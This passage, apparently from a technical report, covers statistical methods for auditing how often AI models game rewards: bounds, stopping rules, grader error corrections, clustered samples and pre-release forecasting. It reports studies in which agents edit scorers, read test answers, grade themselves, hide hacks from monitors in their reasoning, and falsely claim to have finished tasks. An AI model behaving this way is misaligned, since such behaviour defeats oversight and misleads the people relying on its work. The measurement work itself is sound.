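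Mendo also reports that for k of 3 or more, the average squared error, relative to p², is below 1/(k − 2). Stopping after ten finds therefore keeps the typical relative error below about 35%, but in the running example it takes 50,000 reviews on average. A typical error of 10% takes 102 finds and about 510,000 reviews, nearly the same number as a fixed-size audit. Unlike a fixed-size audit, though, this rule lets the auditor plan for a given relative precision without guessing the rate first.

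The disadvantage is that the number of reviews is not known in advance. Chen (2008), in *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling*, points out that it has no upper limit, and studies versions of the plan that stop at a maximum. In the running example, only 12% of audits reach two finds within 3,000 reviews. If the budget runs out after x finds, with x below k, the unbiased estimate is x/n, by the same argument that supports Haldane's estimate.

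Stopping at a find affects bounds on the gaming rate less than it affects estimates of the rate. If the first gamed output appears on review n, the previous n − 1 were clean, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/(n − 1). The 95% lower bound is about 0.05/n. A first find on review 1,200 therefore gives a 90% confidence interval of about 0.004% to 0.25%. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review of methods for deciding when to end a simulation, describes intervals for stopping after a larger number of finds, k, that limit the ratio between the estimate and the true rate.

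### Restarting the count after a fix

Suppose a company will release a model only after 3,000 consecutive clean reviews, to show that its gaming rate is below 0.1%. Whenever a reviewer finds gaming, engineers patch the model and the count restarts at zero. If the patches don't work and the rate is exactly 0.1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Most failed attempts end early, so the average attempt takes only about 950 reviews, and a persistent team could make many attempts.

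With a maximum of ten attempts, the Bonferroni correction requires 5,300 clean reviews in each. If the company doesn't want to set a maximum, it can allow a risk of 2.5% on the first attempt and halve it on each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then needs about 3,700 clean reviews, and each later one needs about 700 more than the one before. The 5% limit holds even if the patches change the rate, because it applies to the chance that any version with a rate at or above 0.1% passes.

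### Looking repeatedly at one count

An auditor who keeps a single, uninterrupted count of gaming cases can recalculate the 3/n bound after every clean review, and announce it at any time, without increasing the 5% risk that it is too low. The bound is too low only if 3/n has fallen below the true rate p, which happens after 3/p reviews. For any announcement to be wrong, the first 3/p reviews must all be clean, which has a 5% chance. Later looks add no risk, because a count that is still zero must also have been zero after 3/p reviews.

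This protection ends with the first find. If the auditor continues and recalculates the exact bound for the number of finds so far after every review, each new count adds another chance that the bound will be too low. For rare gaming, the chance that at least one bound has been too low is 5.0% while the count is zero, 7.6% if the auditor continues through counts of one, 9.4% through two and 10.8% through three, and it keeps growing with further finds. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, show that if ordinary intervals around an average of normally distributed data are recalculated as the sample keeps growing, two of them will eventually fail to overlap, with probability 1.

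### Confidence sequences and their price

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The auditor can therefore look after every review, stop for any reason, and still report the current interval. Pace and Salvan explain a construction that Robbins published in 1970. Before the audit, the auditor chooses a weight for every possible rate. After n reviews, the interval keeps each rate p for which

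probability of the data at rate p ≥ 0.05 × weighted average of that probability over all rates

The guarantee holds because the interval excludes the true rate only if the ratio of the weighted average to the probability at the true rate exceeds 20. This ratio starts at 1, and before each review its expected next value equals its current one. A non-negative quantity with these properties has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

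If all rates from 0 to 100% have equal weight, the average probability of n clean reviews is 1/(n + 1), and the upper limit is

p = 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n) ≈ [3 + ln(n + 1)]/n

After 3,000 clean reviews, the limit is about 0.37%, compared with 0.1% from the fixed-sample bound. Finding one case of reward gaming raises it to 0.45%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 12,400 clean reviews instead of 3,000.

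Much of this extra width comes from giving equal weight to all rates, which puts 99% of the weight on rates above 1%. The guarantee holds for any positive weights chosen in advance, so an auditor who expects gaming to be rare can favour low rates. With weights proportional to (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹, under which the average rate is 0.1%, the upper limit after n clean reviews is (3 + ln(1 + n/1,000))/n. For 3,000 clean reviews that is 0.15%. One find among the 3,000 raises it to 0.22%, compared with 0.158% for one find in a sample of fixed size. Badly chosen weights only make the interval wider, unlike a badly chosen Bayesian prior. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) also gives a one-sided version, which suits an auditor who needs only an upper limit.

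A confidence sequence can replace the rule that restarts the count. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) proposes stopping when the whole interval lies below a limit small enough to count as practically zero, and proves that the chance of falsely declaring the rate practically zero is at most the chosen error level. With the low-rate weights and a limit of 0.1%, an audit that found no gamed outputs could stop after about 4,700 reviews. If a gamed output turned up, the auditor would keep the earlier reviews and continue until the interval fell below the limit.

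That works only while the model stays the same. After a patch, reviews of the old version are not evidence about the new one, so the auditor has to start a new sequence and divide the risk among versions as before. Changing the sampling probabilities during the audit is less of a problem. Zrnic and Candès note that one can also construct a confidence sequence for their sequential estimate, provided that every review probability stays above a known minimum. In a small audit that minimum would be low, so one find could change the estimate a lot, and the interval would have to be wide enough to allow for it.

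## Errors made by graders and reviewers

The formulas for random, stratified, weighted and adaptive samples all assume correct labels. In practice, a reviewer may miss a subtle case of gaming, and a grader, a model or program that labels outputs automatically, may mistake ordinary work for gaming. Recall, r, is the share of gamed outputs that a grader or reviewer labels as gamed. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of clean outputs that receive the same label. If the true gaming rate is p, the share of outputs labelled as gamed is

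L = r · p + f · (1 − p)

When gaming is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so nearly the whole of f goes into the reported rate.

### Missed cases and the zero-failure bound

If there are no false positives, a random review finds gaming with probability rp instead of p. Substituting rp into the derivation of the rule of three gives

p ≈ 3/(nr)

If reviewers find no reward gaming in 3,000 reviews, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.1% with perfect recall, 0.125% with 80% recall and 0.2% with 50% recall. False positives don't invalidate this bound, because they only make a clean sample less likely.

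In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built language-model scanners that search agent transcripts for benchmark flaws, such as answers left where the agent can read them. Their sample sizes account for violations that graders or scanners miss. To rule out a 5% violation rate after finding no violations, they calculate that they need about 75 transcripts if human graders have 80% recall, or about 120 if a scanner has 50% recall.

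The recall in the formula is usually an estimate too. If a reviewer recognises 16 of 20 known gamed outputs, the estimated recall is 80%, but the exact 97.5% lower confidence limit is 56%. Allowing a 2.5% risk of error for the recall and another 2.5% for the sample gives an upper bound on the gaming rate of 3.7/(3,000 × 0.56), or 0.22%, more than twice the original figure.

Human recall can be well below 100%. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Two annotators independently read the same 80 test conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. The capture-recapture reasoning used for METR's two filters gives a recall of about 89% (8 of 9) for the first annotator and about 53% (8 of 15) for the second. Both figures are probably too high if some defects are easier for everyone to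 see. The calculation also assumes that every reported defect is real, which is nearly true, since Zhang and colleagues attribute seven of the eight disagreements to one annotator missing a genuine defect.

### False positives

Suppose a grader with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate checks the log of one million outputs. It flags 160 of the 200 gamed outputs and about 1,000 clean ones. The reported rate is 0.116%, nearly six times the true rate, and 86% of the flags are wrong.

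Dobi and colleagues analyse this problem for Pinterest's measurements of policy-violating content. They approximate the relative error in the reported rate as

f/p − (1 − r + f)

Missed cases can lower the reported rate by at most 100% of the true rate, but the relative overestimate from false positives grows without limit as the true rate p falls. With a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, the reported rate is 90% too high. Lowering recall to 50% would still leave it 50% too high. The two kinds of error cancel when p = f/(1 − r + f), which is about 0.5% for the grader in the running example. That grader overestimates gaming when the true rate is lower than this and underestimates it when the true rate is higher.

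| Calculation in the running example | Correct labels | 80% recall, no false positives | 80% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reported rate | 0.020% | 0.016% | 0.116% |
| Chance that 3,000 random outputs produce no positive label | 55% | 62% | 3% |
| 95% upper bound if they produce none | 0.100% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Random outputs needed for a 95% chance of labelling a gamed one correctly | 15,000 | 18,700 | 18,700, with about 19 false alarms |
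| Outputs per model to detect a doubling of the rate with 80% power | 117,000 | 146,000 | 760,000 |

Detecting a doubling of the true rate becomes much harder because the false positives stay the same. When the true rate rises from 0.02% to 0.04%, the reported rate rises only from 0.116% to 0.132%.

Better sampling doesn't remove this bias. Under Neyman allocation, the 2,500 reviews of unflagged outputs would produce 2.5 false positives on average. Each represents 396 outputs, so they add about 990 to the estimated number of gamed outputs. False positives also affect stopping rules. If a company releases a model only after 3,000 consecutive clean labels, then in 95% of attempts this grader would block a model that never games.

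Human reviewers also make false positives. Dobi and colleagues compared labels from people and language models with labels agreed by policy experts. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language-model labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. At that rate, a person reviewing 3,000 clean outputs would mislabel about 81, though the test set may have contained more borderline items than ordinary traffic. A majority vote of three people lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 points and raised recall by 3.3 points.

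### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If r and f are known, the auditor can recover the true rate from the reported one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Rearranging the formula for L gives

L = f + (r − f) · p

and therefore

p = (L − f)/(r − f)

In the running example, this is (0.11598% − 0.1%)/(80% − 0.1%) = 0.02%, the true rate. But because the numerator subtracts two nearly equal numbers, a small error in f causes a large error in the result.

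| False-positive rate used in the correction | Corrected gaming rate |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.045% |
| 0.09% | 0.033% |
| 0.10% | 0.020% |
| 0.11% | 0.007% |
| 0.12% | −0.005% |

A mistake in recall matters much less. Using 70% instead of 80% gives a corrected rate of 0.023%.

Dobi and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

[Var(L) + p² · Var(r) + (1 − p)² · Var(f)] / (r − f)²

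When the gaming rate p is small, uncertainty in the grader's recall r has almost no effect on the estimate of p because its variance is multiplied by p², while uncertainty in the false positive rate f keeps nearly its full effect. Suppose the auditor estimates f by running the grader on 10,000 outputs that people have verified as clean, and it labels about ten of them as gamed. The standard error of f is then 0.032 percentage points. Dividing by r − f gives a standard error of 0.040 percentage points for the gaming rate, twice the rate of 0.02%. Reducing that error to 10% of the rate would take about 3.9 million verified clean outputs, nearly eight times as many reviews as measuring the gaming rate directly with a random sample.

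Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when correcting a language-model judge's results gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels on a random sample. They assume the judge can label an unlimited number of outputs and the calibration set, which has both human and judge labels, is large. In the running example, their condition requires a false-positive rate below about 1 in 10,400, roughly half the gaming rate. Even with no false positives, it requires recall above 50%.

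The tested judges often failed to meet the condition for improving on the precision of human labels alone, even for common outcomes. None of seven judges met it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model replies.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and monitors the errors separately. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when f reaches about 10% of the reported rate, or when the difference between the grader and human reviewers approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. The grader in the running example would need correction under the first rule because f is 86% of its reported rate, but the correction is also least reliable in that situation.

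The auditor must estimate both error rates on outputs representative of the population. Suppose the grader wrongly labels 1% of clean flagged outputs and 0.01% of clean unflagged ones, and its overall false-positive rate is about 0.02%. Without a correction for the sampling, a validation set with equal numbers of clean flagged and unflagged outputs would put the rate at about 0.5%, roughly 26 times too high. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues estimate error rates on random subsamples of the daily probability sample and weight the results using the same sampling probabilities.

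### Confirming every positive

Correcting for false positives would be unnecessary if the grader almost never made them. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would add only 5% to a gaming rate of 1 in 5,000. By the rule of three, certifying a rate below 1 in 100,000 requires the grader to label about 300,000 clean outputs without an error. Verifying that those outputs are clean would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

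Having an expert read every output that the grader labels as gamed takes far less time. In the running example, that is 1,160 outputs, or about 97 hours. If the expert makes no mistakes, this removes the 1,000 false alarms and leaves 160 real cases. Dividing 160 by the grader's recall of 80% gives the correct total of 200.

Even an imperfect expert can greatly reduce the false-positive rate. If the grader's rate is 0.1% and the expert mistakenly confirms 1% of its false alarms, the combined rate is 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000. Showing that the expert's rate is below 1% takes about 300 false alarms, all correctly rejected, which is a thousandth of the earlier requirement. But the expert can also reject genuine cases. If the expert recognises 95% of the gamed outputs that the grader finds, overall recall falls from 80% to 76%.

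Mohl and colleagues likewise recommend human verification of scanner flags. In their tests, the GPT-5.4 scanners had false-positive rates of 3% to 16%. At those rates, scanning a million clean outputs would produce 30,000 to 160,000 false alarms, too many for an auditor to read. The auditor would have to sample the flagged outputs as a separate stratum.

Pinterest doesn't confirm every positive. When its reported rate changes enough to trigger an alert, it labels the sampled items again and sends the most influential positives to experts. Dobi and colleagues justify this by pointing out that label errors usually raise the reported rate when violations are rare, and that most false positives are borderline cases rather than harmless content. The procedure is a reasonable way to investigate a sudden rise, but an audit that must report an absolute rate needs to confirm every positive, because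 a stable false-positive rate would never trigger an alert. Checking positives also can't reveal a fall in recall.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a grader without estimating r and f separately. The auditor labels a random calibration sample by hand, measures how far the grader's rate exceeds the true rate in that sample, and subtracts the difference from the rate for the whole log:

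p̂ = L − (1/m) · Σ (grader's label − true label)

The sum runs over the m outputs in the calibration sample. The active-inference estimator of Zrnic and Candès has the same structure but allows unequal review probabilities. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the hand-labelled rate and adjusts it using the grader:

p̂ = Y + λ · (L − L_cal)

Here Y is the share of the calibration sample that the reviewers labelled as gamed, and L_cal is the share that the grader labelled as gamed. The auditor chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the grader is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate is close to the one from the reviewers' labels alone.

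Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. They tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% confidence intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

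Those intervals come from roughly 40 to 50 calibration votes per comparison, judges only moderately better than chance, and win rates near 50%. The simulated rates in the study also run only from 10% to 90%. Applying the variance formulas to the running example preserves the order of the methods but shows how little the grader's labels help with a rare event:

| Use of 3,000 trusted reviews | Standard error of the gaming rate |
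|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on random outputs | 0.073% |
| PPI, calibrated on random outputs | 0.059% |
| Random reviews, ignoring the grader | 0.0258% |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.0244% |
| Confirming all 1,160 positives and reviewing 1,840 random negatives | 0.0147% |

Both Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI are worse than ignoring the grader. PPI++ saves only about a tenth of the reviews even with the best λ, which the auditor could not find in practice because the calibration sample contains 0.6 gamed outputs on average. The Rogan-Gladen figure is also theoretical, since 55% of such samples contain no gamed outputs and so can't be used to estimate recall. The last method does best because it uses the grader to choose which outputs people read, as in stratified sampling.

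Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over PPI, which is not valid when the true rate differs between the calibration set and the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen remains valid in that case, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose an auditor assembles a calibration set in which half the outputs are gamed, because a random one would contain almost none, and the grader's rate in that set is about ten percentage points below the true rate. Applying that difference to the log, as PPI does, would give an estimated gaming rate of about 10% instead of 0.02%.

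An auditor can correct prediction-powered inference (PPI) for a calibration set enriched with gaming if the set's outputs were sampled from the log with known inclusion probabilities. This correction is impossible if the outputs came from elsewhere, such as a collection of hacks planted by researchers. The Rogan-Gladen estimator can use such a collection, but its estimate is reliable only if the grader detects planted and natural gaming at the same rate.

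### A gate that reported no defects

The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot reveal missed failures when a grader flags nothing. If the flagged share L is 0, the corrected estimate is −f/(r − f), where f is the grader's false positive rate and r is its true positive rate. This is zero or negative for any grader better than chance. In one batch of 100 test conversations with the ordering agent studied by Zhang and colleagues, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

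The "one in five" in the title refers to a rough recall figure from other evidence. In one batch, the automatic checks caught 2 of the 9 recurring defect patterns that people found, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. The pooled figure across batches was about 18%. These figures are shares of defect patterns, but the correction requires the share of defective conversations that the gate catches.

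The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. It never used the quality scores from the language-model judge, so its recall for defects that appeared only in those scores was zero, and no number of conversations that passed could bound their rate. If the gate had caught 20% of defective conversations, 100 conversations without a reported failure would have given an upper bound of 3/(100 × 0.2), or 15%, on the defect rate.

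In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate did not fail any of those conversations. Of those notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. The scoring form had no category for such faults, and the judge recorded 113 of them under "brand voice".

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. That is correct for their gate, but the 3/(nr) bound still holds for a grader whose recall has a reliable lower limit. Their result also shows why an auditor should measure recall on the final output of the whole system, since testing the judge alone would have missed the broken connection.

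### Why recall is hard to measure

Estimating recall requires outputs that are known to be gamed. Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 verified violations. Finding 100 by random sampling would require reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain a violation, and about 500,000 if 1 in 5,000 do.

They therefore stratified the transcripts by benchmark and by whether a scanner had flagged them, aiming to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, and weighted the results to correct for this selection. They still had difficulty reaching 100 verified violations, and many of their recall estimates were imprecise.

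| Flaw | Transcripts validated | Recall of GPT-5.4 scanner (95% interval) | Recall of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the correct answer | 333 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) |
| Answers easy to guess | 79 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) |
| Tool failure | 167 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) |

The scanners' true recall may be lower than measured, because the human graders could see the scanners' output when they labelled the test transcripts. This may have made them more likely to miss flaws that a scanner didn't mention. A transcript would count as clean if both the scanner and the graders missed its flaws. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels may contain undetected misses.

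The grader's recall depends partly on how many gamed outputs are among its negatives, so reviewing more positives doesn't help to estimate it. As in an elusion test, finding no gaming in a sample of negatives still leaves that number very uncertain. In the running example, with 160 confirmed positives and no gaming found in 1,840 negatives, recall could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

Test environments can supply known cases of gaming with much less work than searching by hand. The tasks in ImpossibleBench have no honest solution, so every pass is a known positive that a researcher can use to measure a monitor's recall. But recall on these tasks is a reliable guide to recall in deployment only if gaming is as easy for the monitor to recognise in deployment as it is in the tests.

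### Recall on a different model

A grader's recall can change when the model it monitors changes. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained these versions and the original model in coding environments that rewarded hacking. All of them learned to hack, but on both ImpossibleBench collections tested, monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's.

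Part of the reason may be that, as Khursheed and colleagues report, the constitution-trained models hacked on some tasks where hacking is harder for monitors to catch. This would lower recall even if the monitor caught any given kind of hack equally often in every model. Khursheed and colleagues also cite an experiment by Colognese and Ward in which models trained to oppose cheating, once they had learned to hack, more often left the hack out of their written reasoning. A monitor that relies on that reasoning would miss more of their hacks. Both studies deliberately trained models to hack, so neither shows how much recall varies between commercial models.

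Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that calibrating a judge on one model and applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to another can bias the estimate. The bias grows in proportion to 1/(r − f), where r and f are the judge's true and false positive rates, so it is worst for poor judges. In one test, language models judged answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with shared calibration and Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Calibrating Rogan-Gladen separately for each model widened the interval enough to include the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, which requires calibration labels from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points,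 and its interval excluded the true difference.

When gaming is rare, a much smaller change in the grader's error rate can mislead the auditor. Suppose two models both game 1 output in 5,000 (0.02%), but the grader's false-positive rate is 0.10% on the old model and 0.12% on the new one. If the auditor used the old calibration for both, the corrected rate for the new model would be 0.045%, and gaming would appear to have more than doubled.

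Having experts confirm every positive prevents errors from false positives but doesn't correct for changes in recall. If the gaming rate rises from 0.020% to 0.025% between an old model and a new one, while recall falls from 80% to 60%, the confirmed rate falls from 0.016% to 0.015%. The new model would appear slightly better, although it games 25% more often.

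## Correlated outputs and unrepresentative samples

Even with perfect labels, the 3/n bound holds only if the outputs are independent and come from the population the claim is about. If an auditor runs the same few tasks many times, the outputs are not independent, and an auditor who reviews artificial tests or last year's traffic may be measuring a different population. The auditor can't detect either problem from the sample alone or fix it by collecting more outputs in the same way.

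### Several outputs from one task

Suppose an auditor runs a model ten times on each of 300 tasks and finds no gaming in the 3,000 outputs. A model may game most of its ten runs on a task that lets it edit its own tests, but it will never game a task with no loophole, however often the task is repeated. After a few clean runs of a task, further runs therefore add little information.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outputs in a group are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

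ρ = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

If one output from a task is gamed, another output from the same task is gamed with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when p is small. So when gaming is rare and ρ is 0.5, a model that has gamed a task once will game it again about half the time.

The design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys, is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. For groups of m outputs each, it is approximately

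design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

The effective sample size is the number of outputs divided by the design effect. With ten outputs per task and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 3,000 outputs are then equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the approximate 95% bound is 3/545, or 0.55%, instead of 0.1%.

| Correlation within a task | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% bound after 3,000 clean outputs |
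|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1,071 | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 1.0% |

These bounds are approximate because the design effect describes variance, while the chance of a clean sample also depends on how gaming rates differ between tasks. If a few tasks are gamed half the time and the rest never, the bound at ρ = 0.5 is 0.50%. If the rates instead follow a beta distribution, which spreads them more smoothly, the bound is 0.34%. For rare gaming in groups of equal size, no pattern with the same correlation can raise the bound noticeably above 0.55%, so the approximation is conservative.

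Choosing ρ is harder. A clean sample has no variance between or within tasks, so it can't be used to estimate ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for model evaluations, but these are zero for a clean sample, because the formula uses the differences between each score and the average. An auditor can use a correlation from an earlier audit that found gaming, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count each task once. Assuming ρ = 1 gives a bound of 1%, which holds for any pattern of gaming if the tasks are a random sample.

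Other studies of language models have often found large correlations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of about nine. Neither study measured gaming, but experiments by Roth and colleagues suggest that correlations for gaming can be even higher, because a model that had once used a planted answer nearly always did so again.

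As m grows, the effective sample size of one group approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this limit to repeated ratings by a grader. On one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the auditor's 300 tasks, a correlation of 0.5 limits the effective sample size to 600, so extra runs could not bring the bound below 0.5%.

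Running 3,000 different tasks once each brings the bound back to 0.1%, whatever the correlation. So does drawing 3,000 outputs individually at random from a log. Even if all 200 gamed outputs in the running example came from one customer's project, each random draw would still have a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting a gamed output, and the bound would be valid for that log. It might not predict next month's rate well, because the project could end or double in size.

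### Gaming concentrated in certain tasks

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how strongly gaming depends on the task. Each of 17 language models ran one complete session on each of 38 tasks. The instructions set a passing score as the goal and neither encouraged nor forbade hacking. A language model then read the whole record of each session, along with automatic checks for actions such as opening a file of test answers or editing the scorer.

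Agents hacked in 30.5% of runs on 20 research-pipeline tasks, such as training a classifier, reproducing a published result or writing a report. The rate was 2.9% on 18 task-specific tasks, which mostly asked for a particular piece of code, such as a faster encryption routine. All 17 models hacked at least three tasks, and Huang and colleagues report that task structure explained much more of the variation than the choice of model did. In one research task, the agent had to build the test for another model, and the scorer accepted whatever result the agent reported. Every model that ran this task built its own evaluation and graded itself.

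Even if every task within a type had the same hacking rate, the difference between the two types would produce an intraclass correlation of about 0.13 between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task, that correlation more than halves the effective sample size. The true correlation is probably higher, since hacking was far more common on some tasks than on others of the same type.

The tasks all had scorers with known weaknesses, so neither percentage estimates a rate in deployment, but the tenfold difference shows how much a measured rate depends on the mix of tasks. At these rates, an audit sample with 10% research-pipeline tasks would give an overall rate of 5.7%. If research-pipeline tasks made up half of the deployed model's work, the true rate would be 16.7%. A larger sample with the same mix would reduce the uncertainty around 5.7% without moving the estimate closer to 16.7%.

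Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats representative inputs as a requirement separate from sample size. An auditor can meet this requirement for a model already in service by sampling randomly from its log. Before release, there is no log of the new model's outputs, so the auditor has to find a substitute for its future traffic.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

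OpenAI instead replays conversations that users had with the previous model. Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent traffic, cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders count each kind of misbehaviour in these simulated replies, and the resulting rates serve as forecasts. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model to check the forecasts.

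The study's 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026, and its graders checked them for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories covered disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material. The other nine covered deception and similar behaviour, including calculator hacking, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 before looking at its production results, and reconstructed forecasts for the earlier releases afterwards.

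Along with the hypothesis about new kinds of misalignment, they registered two about accuracy. They predicted that the simulation would beat a baseline that assumes every rate stays the same as for the previous model, and that it would also beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, the hand-picked difficult conversations in OpenAI's system cards. The Challenging Prompts baseline exists only for nine categories of disallowed content. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which is high when the forecast made the observed count improbable.

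OpenAI's summary calls the forecasts "pre-registered", but Williams and colleagues revised them after GPT-5.4's release. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After it, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team examined the outcomes.

They then found two errors after seeing the outcomes. One was a programming mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which had made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. Both corrections counted against their own method, and they report the results at every stage:

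| Forecasts | Categories where simulation beat the previous rate | p-value | Categories where simulation beat Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised version, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final version, with corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of an average score at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage. The results did not support the hypothesis that simulation beats the previous rate at any stage. In the final version, the simulation's average score was slightly worse than the baseline's, and two categories, invented facts and calculator hacking, accounted for more than the whole deficit. The p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts is below the usual 0.05 limit, but Williams and colleagues say the comparison should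 not count as confirmatory because they made the final corrections after seeing the results.

A forecast of no change is hard to beat when many rates hardly change. Simulation came closer to the GPT-5.4 rate than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. One of those 8 categories covers cases where the model misstates what its tools returned. Its rate rose from 65.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation had forecast 198.2.

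Simulation was also better at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, a disallowed-content rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. This is the most useful result for a company deciding whether to release a model, though most of these cases come from the retrospective forecasts.

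### The missed rise in calculator hacking

The simulation forecast that calculator hacking would fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 replies to 1.7. The rate in production was 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's.

Chance can't explain a gap this large. Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count before calculating a forecast, so a simulation with no calculator hacking would still need about 29,000 replies to produce a forecast as low as 1.7. At the production rate, that many replies would contain about ten cases on average, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 30,000. A larger simulation would make chance an even less likely explanation. Sampling noise in the production figure can't account for the gap either, since 100,000 replies at that rate would give a relative standard error of only 17%.

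An auditor who treated the simulated replies as deployment traffic would have reported an upper bound that was far too low. One case in 100,000 replies gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7 per 100,000, which is valid for the simulated population but less than a seventh of the rate that users encountered.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. This splits the total error into two ratios:

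forecast / production rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / production rate)

Both rates in the first ratio come from simulation, so that ratio isolates the effect of using conversations from GPT-5.2's users. The second ratio compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it isolates the effect of differences between the simulated environment and the real product. The errors from these two effects can partly cancel.

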